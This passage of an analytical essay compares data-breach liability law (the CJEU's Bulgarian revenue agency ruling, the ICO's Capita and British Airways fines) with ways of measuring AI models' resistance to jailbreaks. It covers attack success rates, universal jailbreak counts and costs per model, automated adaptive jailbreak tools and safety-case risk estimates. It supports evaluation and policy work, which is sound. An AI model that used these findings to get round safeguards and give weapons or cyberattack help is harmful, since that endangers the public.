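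In July 2019 Bulgarian news media revealed that intruders had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computer system and that personal data from it was online. The intrusion affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, whom the court calls VB, asked for 1,000 leva, about €510. She said she feared that somebody would misuse her data, or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her. The agency produced documents to show that it had taken all necessary precautions, and argued that it could not be liable for an attack by outsiders. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred several questions to the CJEU.

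The CJEU held that a breach does not by itself prove that an organisation's measures were inappropriate. The words "appropriate to the risk" describe a system for managing risk, and the legislators did not claim that anyone could eliminate it. The judges added that the GDPR's requirement for organisations to demonstrate that their measures were appropriate would make no sense if they had to prevent every breach. The FTC took the same position on breaches in its 2014 statement. The judges also wrote that organisations must try to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible", which sounds stricter. Read literally, that phrase would leave no place for cost, which the judges included elsewhere in their test, so it is probably better read as a description of the aim.

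A national court has to judge the measures in two stages. It first identifies the risks that the processing creates, with their likelihood and severity. It then asks whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the kind of processing. The organisation has some discretion in choosing its measures, but the court must examine their substance, including how the organisation applied them and what effect they had in practice, not only what the organisation intended. Under this test, M.D. Anderson could not have won merely by pointing to its encryption policy, because a judge would have had to consider how far the hospital's staff actually encrypted their laptops. This moves the test some way from process towards outcome, although the CJEU set no level of protection that an organisation must reach.

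The judges also held that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate, even when somebody sues it for compensation. They relied on the GDPR's requirement that organisations be able to demonstrate compliance. They also reasoned that the burden encourages organisations to do all they can to prevent breaches, and that the right to compensation would lose much of its value if claimants had to prove what was wrong inside the organisation's computer system. According to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023), the court's adviser, Giovanni Pitruzzella, had described the result as liability for presumed fault.

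The Bulgarian judges had asked whether an expert's report was necessary and sufficient to prove that security measures were appropriate. The CJEU said that national courts may not treat a report as always necessary or always sufficient. A report may be superfluous if, for example, an independent authority has recently reviewed the measures. Nor may a court automatically conclude from a favourable report that the measures were appropriate, because the claimant has a right to an impartial judge's own assessment. Under Wyndham's settlement with the FTC, by contrast, an assessor's certificate generally settled, until the next assessment, whether the company's programme was reasonable.

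An outsider's attack does not automatically excuse the organisation either. The organisation has to pay if it made the attack possible by neglecting its security duty, unless it proves that this failing did not cause the claimant's damage. Judge Ambro had rejected a similar defence in the Wyndham case, but there the FTC would have had to prove its allegations at trial.

Finally, the CJEU accepted that fear of future misuse can count as damage, provided the claimant shows that she suffered it and the national court finds it well founded. If all six million people had claimed what VB did and won, the agency would have owed about €3 billion, so it matters who has to prove what. The CJEU did not rule on whether the agency's security had been good enough.

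### Capita: what the standards said

The fullest application of Article 32 to one company's security comes from Britain. In October 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the British version of the GDPR, fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million. CJEU rulings after 2020 do not bind British courts, but the British Article 32 has the same wording as the EU's in every respect that matters here.

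The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes the attack. At 07:52 on 22 March 2023 a Capita employee's computer downloaded a malicious file, probably from a website. Capita's security software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes. Just over four hours later the attacker was using an administrator's account that controlled a whole section of the network. Capita disconnected the first computer from the network on the evening of 24 March, but by then the attacker had access elsewhere. On 29 and 30 March the attacker copied almost a terabyte of data, including records on more than 6.6 million people, and then locked Capita's staff out of their systems.

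The ICO acknowledged that it had to use its own judgement on what was "appropriate", and it supported that judgement with guidance from other bodies. The most important guidance concerned tiering, which divides administrators' accounts into levels so that a thief who steals one account cannot reach more powerful ones. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on cyber security, had recommended tiering in February 2018 and again in 2020, and Microsoft had published similar advice. The ICO also cited the international standard ISO 27001 and the CIS controls, which California's attorney general had adopted in 2016. Capita had neither tiering nor an equivalent before the attack and could not explain why.

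Capita's ISO 27001 accreditation did not protect it. The ICO judged the company against that standard and found that it had not acted on known weaknesses as the standard requires.

The ICO cited version 8.1 of the CIS controls, which the Center for Internet Security released in June 2024, more than a year after the attack. It explained in a note that the controls had included the relevant requirements since 2015, so the later release date was not a problem in this case. That explanation would be weak for a new safeguard, because a regulator that judged a model's filter against a list published a year after the harm would be holding the developer to knowledge the developer may not have had.

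### Test results that nobody passed on

Between March 2022 and March 2023, Capita commissioned or ran 139 penetration tests (trial attacks). None covered the systems from which the attacker took data, because those systems did not meet Capita's criteria for testing. The ICO considered this a failing in itself, since Capita had ignored how sensitive the data was when it set the criteria. The ICO's notice says Capita had not shown that those systems were ever tested, but its press statement, *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), says they were tested once, at the start.

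Tests elsewhere had found the weakness that mattered. In August 2022 testers warned that Capita's most powerful accounts could log in to ordinary servers, where an attacker could pick up traces of their passwords. In January 2023 they found the same problem in another part of the business and rated it high risk. In February they retested the first part, and the problem was still there. On 22 March, the day the attacker got in, Capita fixed the January finding, but the February finding was still open.

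Capita said that each business unit managed its own tests and that it could not analyse the results together. But its written policy required the units to send their reports to a central security office. The ICO concluded that Capita knew, or ought to have known, that it had the same weakness across the company. The ICO accepted that testing the entire network might not be feasible, but thought this made it more important to share the lessons of smaller tests. A model developer would make the same mistake if it found a jailbreak while testing one product and fixed it only there, even though several other products used the same model.

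Companies might test less if their own test reports could be used against them. Article 32 reduces this incentive because an organisation without a regular testing process may be in breach for that reason alone.

### The 58 hours

Capita's response to the alert was harder for the ICO to judge, because no published standard sets a response time. ISO 27001 and NIST guidance call for timely or rapid action without giving a number of hours. The ICO therefore built its own benchmark from 16 other companies that sell security monitoring through a British government marketplace, comparing their advertised response times for serious alerts with Capita's.

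| Response to a serious alert | Time |
|---|---|
| Fastest target among the 16 companies | 15 minutes |
| Capita's own target | 1 hour |
| Average target among the 16 companies | about 1 hour 8 minutes |
| Slowest target among the 16 companies | 4 hours |
| Time the attacker took, after the alert, to use an administrator's account | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| Capita's actual response | 58 hours 7 minutes |

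The comparison is flawed because it sets 16 promised response times against the 58 hours Capita actually took. Capita aimed to answer 95 per cent of such alerts within an hour but had managed fewer than 30 per cent each month since November 2022, and nobody checked whether its rivals did better. The flaw hardly matters at 58 hours, but it would matter a great deal if Capita had taken five.

Capita objected that the ICO should not enforce an internal target that was deliberately ambitious. The ICO answered that Article 32 covers organisational measures and how a company carries them out, so it could consider the target along with common practice in the industry. Capita's objection has some merit, because companies may set less demanding targets if they expect regulators to cite them. The ICO reduced that risk by comparing the target with industry practice. It also had evidence that the target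 was sensible, because a response within an hour, or even within four, would probably have confined the attack to one computer.

Capita also said that its software had stopped the malicious file automatically. The ICO replied that by then the file had already brought in the attacker's tools, and that only a person could isolate the computer. Capita often had one analyst per shift to handle all the alerts.

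### Cost, and what Capita could afford

The ICO conceded that tiering across a network of Capita's size was complex and potentially expensive. It held that the security benefit and the danger to millions of people justified the expense for a company with Capita's resources. Like the FTC in its complaints, it put no figures on the expense, the benefit or the danger. Microsoft set up the foundations of tiering for Capita during the recovery, and the ICO took this as showing that Capita could have done so earlier. It reasoned the same way about the analysts, whose number Capita more than doubled after the attack.

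Under the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally may not use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because defendants might otherwise put off repairs. She may use it to show that the repair was feasible if the defendant disputes this. Model developers often change their safeguards within days of a reported jailbreak, so a law that treated each fix as an admission would discourage quick fixes. The ICO mostly used Capita's repairs to show what was feasible, which is more defensible than using them to prove negligence.

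The ICO dated the lack of tiering from 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, and the slow responses from September 2022. Capita had been in breach for almost five years before the attack.

### From £45 million to £14 million

In April 2025 the ICO told Capita that it intended to fine the company £45 million. It eventually set the fine at £14 million, using a calculation that had little to do with how bad Capita's security was.

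The law caps the fine for breaking the GDPR's general security principle, which binds organisations that control data, at 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. The cap for breaking Article 32 alone is 2 per cent. The ICO fined two companies in the group: the parent, whose cap was about £96.9 million, and its pensions subsidiary, whose cap was about £48.4 million. The ICO started at 40 per cent of the cap for the parent and 65 per cent for the subsidiary, which had held the stolen records of 5.7 million people. After adjustments, including credit for helping the people affected and for admitting fault, the total was £58.1 million.

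The ICO then cut both fines by 65 per cent, to a combined £20.3 million. Its reasons included that both companies had committed the same failings, that Capita's profit margins were low, that Capita had admitted liability, and that a heavy fine might affect economic growth. Capita agreed not to appeal, and the ICO reduced the total to £14 million, about £2.10 for each person whose data the attacker took. Almost 4,000 people were also suing Capita in the High Court.

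The amount of the fine is therefore weak evidence of how good the safeguards were. The ICO kept its finding that they were inadequate each time it reduced the fine, and Capita admitted that they were. Because Capita settled, no tribunal has tested the ICO's use of rivals' targets or its view of the cost.

The British Airways case followed a similar course. In 2018 an attacker used stolen login details to enter the airline's network and altered its website so that customers' card details went to a lookalike address, BAways.com. The ICO proposed a fine of £183.39 million but imposed £20 million, according to Hunton's *ICO Fines British Airways £20 Million for Security Breach*. The ICO said in its *Penalty Notice* (2020) that it had taken mitigating factors and the impact of the Covid-19 pandemic into account. Unlike Capita, the airline did not admit liability.

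The ICO's reasoning in the British Airways case was an early version of its approach to Capita. Hogan Lovells' *Five conclusions from the UK ICO's British Airways fine* points out that the ICO relied heavily on industry standards and other bodies' technical guidance. The National Law Review's *ICO Issues Record £20 Million Fine to British Airways* reports the ICO's view that the airline could have limited staff access, tested its systems rigorously and required a second login step. Simmons & Simmons' *British Airways Penalty Notice* adds that the ICO did not infer a breach of duty from the attack alone, three years before the CJEU ruled the same way. The ICO also refused to hold airlines to a lower standard than other industries, consistent with *The T.J. Hooper*. It found that the attack was not sophisticated enough to excuse the airline, which implies that a more sophisticated one might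 have helped its case.

### Who has to prove it

Under the GDPR, the company bears the burden of proof from the start. In an American negligence suit, the injured person has to prove that the company was careless, and the FTC has to prove its own charges. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code is an exception, since it leaves the loss with the bank unless the bank's procedure meets the test. Ohio puts the burden on the company only if the company relies on the safe harbour.

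The burden of proof decides a case when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, which could happen often with jailbreaks. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write a worm, and a victim of the worm sues the developer. The developer has a few records of testing its filter, and two equally good experts disagree about whether the filter was adequate. Whichever side has the burden of proof would lose.

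The best argument for placing the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer has the evidence. The victim cannot see the test results, the filter's settings or the conversation in which the criminal got help. American claimants can get some of this evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and they have wider rights to it than claimants in most of Europe. But discovery cannot produce records that the developer never made, and a developer that expects to have to prove its case will keep better records.

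However, a careful developer might lose because it could not document its care, and small developers would find documentation hardest. Fear of losing could also lead developers to make their filters too strict and refuse legitimate requests. The CJEU softened the rule by holding that a breach does not by itself prove the safeguards were inadequate. A legislature could soften it further by requiring the developer to keep and produce records while leaving the claimant to persuade the judge. The claimant would then lose an evenly balanced case, but the judge could count a missing record against the developer.

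In Capita's case, the ICO made its findings on the balance of probabilities but counted gaps in the evidence against the company. Capita had no evidence that it had ever restricted its administrators' accounts as the guidance advised, so the ICO inferred that the company never had.

The FTC and the ICO use similar evidence of what protection was available. The FTC has usually cited public warnings, free or cheap tools and, in some later cases, its own earlier complaints. The ICO relied more on detailed guidance from other bodies, and also used its survey of suppliers and Capita's internal documents. An American company can argue, as Wyndham did, that it had no fair notice. Capita made a similar complaint about the ICO's fining guidance, which appeared a year after the attack. The ICO rejected it because the statutory basis for fines had existed since 2018.

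Both regulators have had fairly easy decisions to make, because the precautions in question were old and well documented. The NCSC had recommended tiering five years before the attack on Capita. A judge deciding whether a jailbreak filter matched the state of the art would have little guidance that old to consult, and would first need to know how well the best filters of the time worked.

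## 2023 to 2026: what tests can show about a model's safeguards

The ICO could measure Capita's response to an alert in hours and compare it with what 16 competitors promised. No single number describes a model's safeguards as clearly. Testers mostly use four measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in a test that obtain the forbidden help. If testers send a model 500 attacks and 10 work, the rate is 2 per cent. The rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose and how long they let each conversation run. *Proprietary Problems*, a study of 15 models by the network-equipment company Cisco, recommends reporting separate rates for single messages and for longer conversations, and having a person review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Cisco sells security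 products and gains when companies test more, but the advice is sensible because a developer could otherwise quote in court whichever rate looked better.

In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, estimated the chance that one attempt to get help with weapons would succeed against models released in November 2026. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9 and 6.2 per cent. An attempt was about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra for chemical weapons, but only about twice as likely for biological weapons.

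A single successful jailbreak may give an attacker only one answer, so testers also count universal jailbreaks. The count depends on how many of the requests in a subject area an attack must unlock to qualify, and testers set different thresholds.

The third measure is effort, the expert time or money needed to find a universal jailbreak. Testing laboratories rate safes in much the same way, by how many minutes a skilled person with tools needs to open them. Nobody expects a safe to be impossible to open, and buyers with more to protect pay for a longer rating. Effort is probably the easiest of the four measures for a jury to understand.

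The other three measures reward a model for refusing everything, so testers also need to count false refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process. The lab now lists the set as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published in December, introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common attacks.

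A developer that reports only its resistance to attacks, or only its false refusals, has given a judge half of Hand's comparison.

### What screening buys, and what it costs

The fullest published evidence on both sides concerns classifiers, which are screening programs. Early in 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Mrinank Sharma described classifiers it had built mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a first version, and none found a universal jailbreak. But that version refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

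The team then built a lighter version of the classifiers and tested it with 10,000 machine-written attacks. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that worked from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic that the service refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. A service with 10 million requests a day would refuse 38,000 more of them, though some of those would have been harmful.

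Those results come from two different systems. The version that went 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak was too strict to sell, and the modest burden was measured on a lighter one. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a lighter version in February 2025, four people got answers to all eight of its forbidden questions within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A developer that cited the first version's resistance and the second version's low false refusals in defense of its safeguards would be combining results that no single system achieved. A court should require all the figures to come from the system that was running when the harm occurred.

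The burden of running such safeguards has since fallen a long way. In January 2026 another Anthropic team, led by Hoagy Cunningham, reported a design that checked every exchange with a method that needs little computing power and sent only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The design used about one fortieth as much computing power as the classifier the team started from. It refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would be 5,000 requests a day in the same imaginary service. In 1,700 hours of attacks, no attacker got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

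Anthropic ran these studies on its own product and has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. The figures also come from the narrow subject of weapons. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for the detailed steps of making a nerve agent, so a filter can block such requests with little effect on legitimate users. Conversations about suicide, as in the Raine case, or about network security are much harder to sort, because people in distress and honest engineers use the same words as the people a filter is meant to stop. A low rate of false refusals for weapons is therefore weak evidence of how often a strict filter would wrongly refuse people on those subjects.

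### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. In December 2025 it published its first public account of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute reported that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried, but that the time needed to find them was rising for some models and some kinds of request. For biological misuse, that time grew 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

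In a talk the same month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, said the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He also found almost no relationship between models' general ability and their resistance to jailbreaks, with differences in ability accounting for about a tenth of the differences in resistance. Davies concluded that resistance comes from engineering effort spent on safeguards. That weakens a defence some developers might try, that a more capable model will learn to protect itself, and suggests that resistance depends more on what a company chooses to do. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also noted that protection still varied across companies.

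Seven hours is a large improvement but still less than one working day. Government specialists needed that long, so an ordinary criminal might take weeks or fail. But the figure measures only the effort of finding a jailbreak the first time. Once it is published, other people may be able to paste it in a minute, much as hundreds of people copied one thief's method at Nomad. A developer that finds and blocks published jailbreaks quickly can therefore offer better protection than one whose safeguards take longer to break the first time.

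Breaking safeguards may also be starting to require less expert time. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool needs computing power more than expertise.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

The institute's published figures do not name the models, so a judge could not use them to compare developers. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which names the models it compares. The researchers tested the leading models of four companies during June and July. They assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Outside specialists reviewed half of them.

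The team tried 1,500 attacks on each model. A program drew 1,000 of them at random from a very large pool, and one experienced tester chose the other 500. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of the five areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks |
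|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | about $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | about $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | over $14,000, if any exists | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | over $14,000, if any exists | 0 |

The expert's attacks succeeded far more often than the random ones, working 77 per cent of the time on Grok and 46 per cent on Gemini. But across the ten combinations of these two models and five areas, the random attacks nearly always did best where the expert did best. A developer can therefore use a cheap random test to find where its safeguards are weak, even if the test understates how weak they are.

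Progress can also be uneven within one company. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5, but found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas. A ruling that a model's safeguards were adequate would therefore have to name the kind of harm.

The $58 is the team's spending on the random search against Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives $24 for cyber alone. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply and stops at the first that works. That came to $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. For an attacker who skips the screening, it was $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. All these figures leave out biology, where the random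 search found nothing, and assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

The dollar amounts therefore vary more than tenfold with the method of calculation, but the models' ranking stays the same. A legal test that compared a developer with its competitors could rely on this kind of evidence, but a test that required a jailbreak to cost at least $1,000 could not, because Gemini passes under one method and fails under the others, although Grok fails under all of them.

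The figure of more than $14,000 is even less of a measurement. It is the same for every model and area in which the team found no working attack, because it depends on how much testing the team did. If FAR.AI had tested ten times as many attacks and still found none that worked, the floor would have been higher even though the models were no safer.

### What the comparison leaves out

Three automated graders decided whether each answer amounted to real help. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless ones and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks. In biology, the graders missed a third. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that always worked in biology would have scored only 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold. Some attacks on the older Grok did cross it, so the misses were probably not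 even. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of how well Grok and Gemini are protected than it seems. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the undercount and argue that it does not change the ranking.

The graders did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct. They also scored only responses to harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would have tied for first. Anyone using the leaderboard to judge whether a safeguard is adequate would also need a test of false refusals.

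FAR.AI's largest exclusion was adaptive attacks, which it left out deliberately. In these, the attacker or a program watches how the target responds and adjusts until something works. They cost more to run, but they can succeed against strong safeguards where fixed attacks stop making progress. The technique that the British institute announced in February is adaptive. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every fixed attack, but the comparison did not test them against adaptive ones.

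Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. That is true, but it does little to explain why two competitors had none. Anthropic attributed its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not answer a reporter's request for comment. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release, and Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since July.

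### The Minimal Standard

Timm and colleagues set out a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds in their collection can reliably make the model give real help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They say that failing the standard "guarantees a lack of state-of-the-art security", because several developers already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks. They add that meeting it does not prove a model is secure, because the standard leaves out some attacks and some kinds of harm.

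The argument for the first claim would be familiar to the FTC. The danger was foreseeable because many of the attacks came from public sources, and a remedy was available because competitors were using it. Two companies passed the same test, which is good evidence that passing was possible. The claim about cost is weaker. FAR.AI writes that a developer can meet the standard "simply by implementing best-practice defenses", but it also says that the strongest safeguards came from more than a year of repeated work, so a company that started in June could not have been ready by July. Whether or not the standard should carry legal weight, a judge who used it would need to ask how long the developer had had to catch up.

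### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts on a model and every one fails. It is tempting to call the model unbreakable. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. If p were 0.3 per cent, that would be

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

A model whose safeguards fail in 0.3 per cent of attempts would pass 1,000 attempts without a failure about one time in twenty, and a weaker model would do so less often. Statisticians therefore say that such a result rules out failure rates above 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. They estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of attempts.

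Now suppose that p really is 0.3 per cent and an attacker also makes 1,000 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.95

A model that resists all 1,000 attempts in a test could still be broken 19 times out of 20 by an attacker who also makes 1,000 attempts. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. To be 95 per cent confident that such an attacker has no more than a 5 per cent chance of success, testers would need about 58,000 failed attempts in a row.

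The same arithmetic applies to the FAR.AI tests that found no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI drew its random attacks from a pool of more than 100 million, so even if a sample of 1,000 contains no universal jailbreak, the pool could still contain 300,000.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Real attacks are very different. In Gray Swan's public challenge in November 2026, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8 per cent of the messages got through. If each message had an independent 2.8 per cent chance of success, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages on average, yet only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages, but differences in skill must explain much of the gap. The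 calculation therefore overstates the danger from an unskilled attacker and understates the danger from a skilled one, who learns from each failure.

It also assumes that the attacker uses the same range of attacks as the testers, and that the testers notice every success. If graders missed 23.6 per cent of successes, as FAR.AI's did, the upper limit would rise from 0.3 to about 0.39 per cent.

Finally, it assumes that the developer does nothing while someone makes 1,000 attempts. If account monitoring closes the account after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance of success at a rate of 0.3 per cent falls from 95 per cent to about 6 per cent, although opening another account would allow more attempts. The developer therefore has some control over how many attempts an attacker gets, which a test of the filter alone does not measure. A developer with an average filter and quick account bans might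 protect the public better than one with an excellent filter and no monitoring.

### From test results to an estimate of risk

In early 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which sets out five steps for a developer assembling such evidence. First, the developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. Second, it lists the safeguards, including those that keep dangerous people off the service and those that keep the other safeguards working over time. Third, it collects evidence that they work, with outsiders either gathering or checking the evidence. Fourth, it plans regular retesting. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the retesting plan together are enough, and writes down why.

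These steps amount to a process test. They resemble the security programme that the FTC ordered Microsoft to run in 2002, but place more emphasis on evidence. They leave the developer to decide how much protection is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the open question as which measurements to use and what thresholds to set for them.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way a developer could argue that its safeguards are adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the paper's example, an imaginary developer has an assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm in one particular way. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer must show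 that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year.

The developer starts by paying a red team to try to get past the safeguards. Specialists write a set of requests that represent what a criminal would need to ask. Each red-team member tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many that person has succeeded with after each hour of effort. The members should be more skilled than the novices they represent, earn more if they succeed, and own no shares in the company.

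The developer tests account bans separately because banning the red team would slow the main test. It tells the red team when they would have lost their accounts and adds the time a real user would need to get a new one, which a second red team measures. The result is an estimate of how many days a novice would spend getting past the safeguards for any given number of requests.

The next step turns days into risk. Specialists estimate how many attempts at the crime occur each year (a), how much damage a success does (D), how much time different attackers are willing to spend, and the chance p(t) that someone succeeds after t days of work. With f(t) describing how attackers' available time is spread, the expected yearly harm is

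R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over impatient and patient attackers. The developer calculates this average for a world without the assistant and for one with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds, which the team calls uplift.

The formula represents safeguards as lost time. A criminal who could have made enough progress in 24 days with an unprotected assistant might need 60 days with a protected one, because getting past the safeguards takes him 36 days. If he gives up after 60 days, he has made only as much progress as he would have made in 24 days without the safeguards.

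Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, each gives it 60 days, and each success does $500 million of damage.

| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2 per cent | $20 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2 per cent | $200 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.5 per cent | $50 million |

The safeguarded assistant adds $30 million of expected harm a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit set by the developer or by law. The table also gives a figure for one side of Hand's formula, which no court or regulator in the data-breach cases did. The safeguards avert $150 million of expected harm a year, so a careful developer would adopt them if their cost, including the harm from false refusals, is less than that.

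A safety case also has to hold when people discover new jailbreaks. The imaginary developer keeps its red team working after release and promises to fix any problem, or restrict access, within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all the safeguards. In their example, the yearly risk took three months to pass the limit because novices needed time to finish what they had started, so responding within a month was quick enough. This reasoning works only when the harm takes time, and they say this kind of safety case is hard to justify where somebody could do great harm with a few answers in an afternoon.

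The team calls its risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but considers it more useful than no estimate. Much of its evidence is specialists' judgement on matters such as how many people attempt the crime and how long they persist. With the same safeguards, the added harm is $30 million if there are 20 attempts a year and $300 million if there are 200, and testing the model cannot establish how many attempts there are. In a lawsuit, each side would hire experts who preferred its own figure, much as in Judge Tjoflat's imaginary hearing about LabMD. A developer that wrote down its estimates before release would at least have a record of what it believed at the time, which a judge could compare with what its red team had told it.

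## 2024 to 2026: statutes and codes for the most capable models

A written risk estimate can help a judge only if the developer made one. In 2024 California's legislators tried to require companies that train the most capable models to assess the dangers and adopt safeguards before release. Since then California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted laws for these companies, with duties that differ a good deal in strength.

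### SB 1047: reasonable care

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Before releasing one, a developer had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harms. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. A separate clause barred release if the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm.

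The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* analyzed an early version of the bill and compared it with the state's existing negligence rule. The bill's main addition was to let the attorney general sue before anyone was injured.

Developers had to "consider industry best practices" and guidance from bodies such as NIST, but did not have to follow either. A judge deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have looked at the quality of its written safety protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. The judge would also have asked whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of companies with similarly powerful models. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive".

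This test put the approach of *The T.J. Hooper* into statutory form. It was a process test that compared companies' protocols and how they carried them out, and a benchmark ranking like FAR.AI's would have counted only as one item of evidence about them.

The drafters also addressed the vagueness that made the FTC's order against LabMD unenforceable. They left the general duty vague, but each developer would have had to write a protocol with specific terms for itself. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had met them. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

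The attorney general could have sought a penalty only if a violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. If the computing cost $200 million, the maximum would have been $20 million and then $60 million. A court could also have awarded damages. Contract terms that shifted the liability to a customer would have been void, so a developer could not have relied on a waiver like the one BancorpSouth obtained from Choice.

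### The case for the bill and the veto

An early version of California's SB 1047 passed the state Senate 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The committee opened its analysis with a statement from current and former employees of leading AI companies, who warned of serious risks. They added that the companies had acknowledged these risks, which in legal terms is an argument that the risks are foreseeable.

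The bill's opponents included OpenAI, which preferred federal rules, while Anthropic concluded after late amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. People who publish models for anyone to download raised a serious objection. The bill held developers responsible for copies that others had altered with up to a set amount of further training. Once a model is public, a stranger can train the refusals out of it, and the developer has no filter or account monitoring to fall back on. For a company that publishes its models, "appropriate safeguards" might have meant not publishing at all. Opponents thought this would end open publication of powerful models. Supporters could reply that a model should stay private if it could help kill thousands of people and nobody could protect it after release.

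Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security. These objections concern the choice of companies, and a legislature could have met them by applying the same test to more models. The law he signed a year later puts its main duties on an even narrower group of companies.

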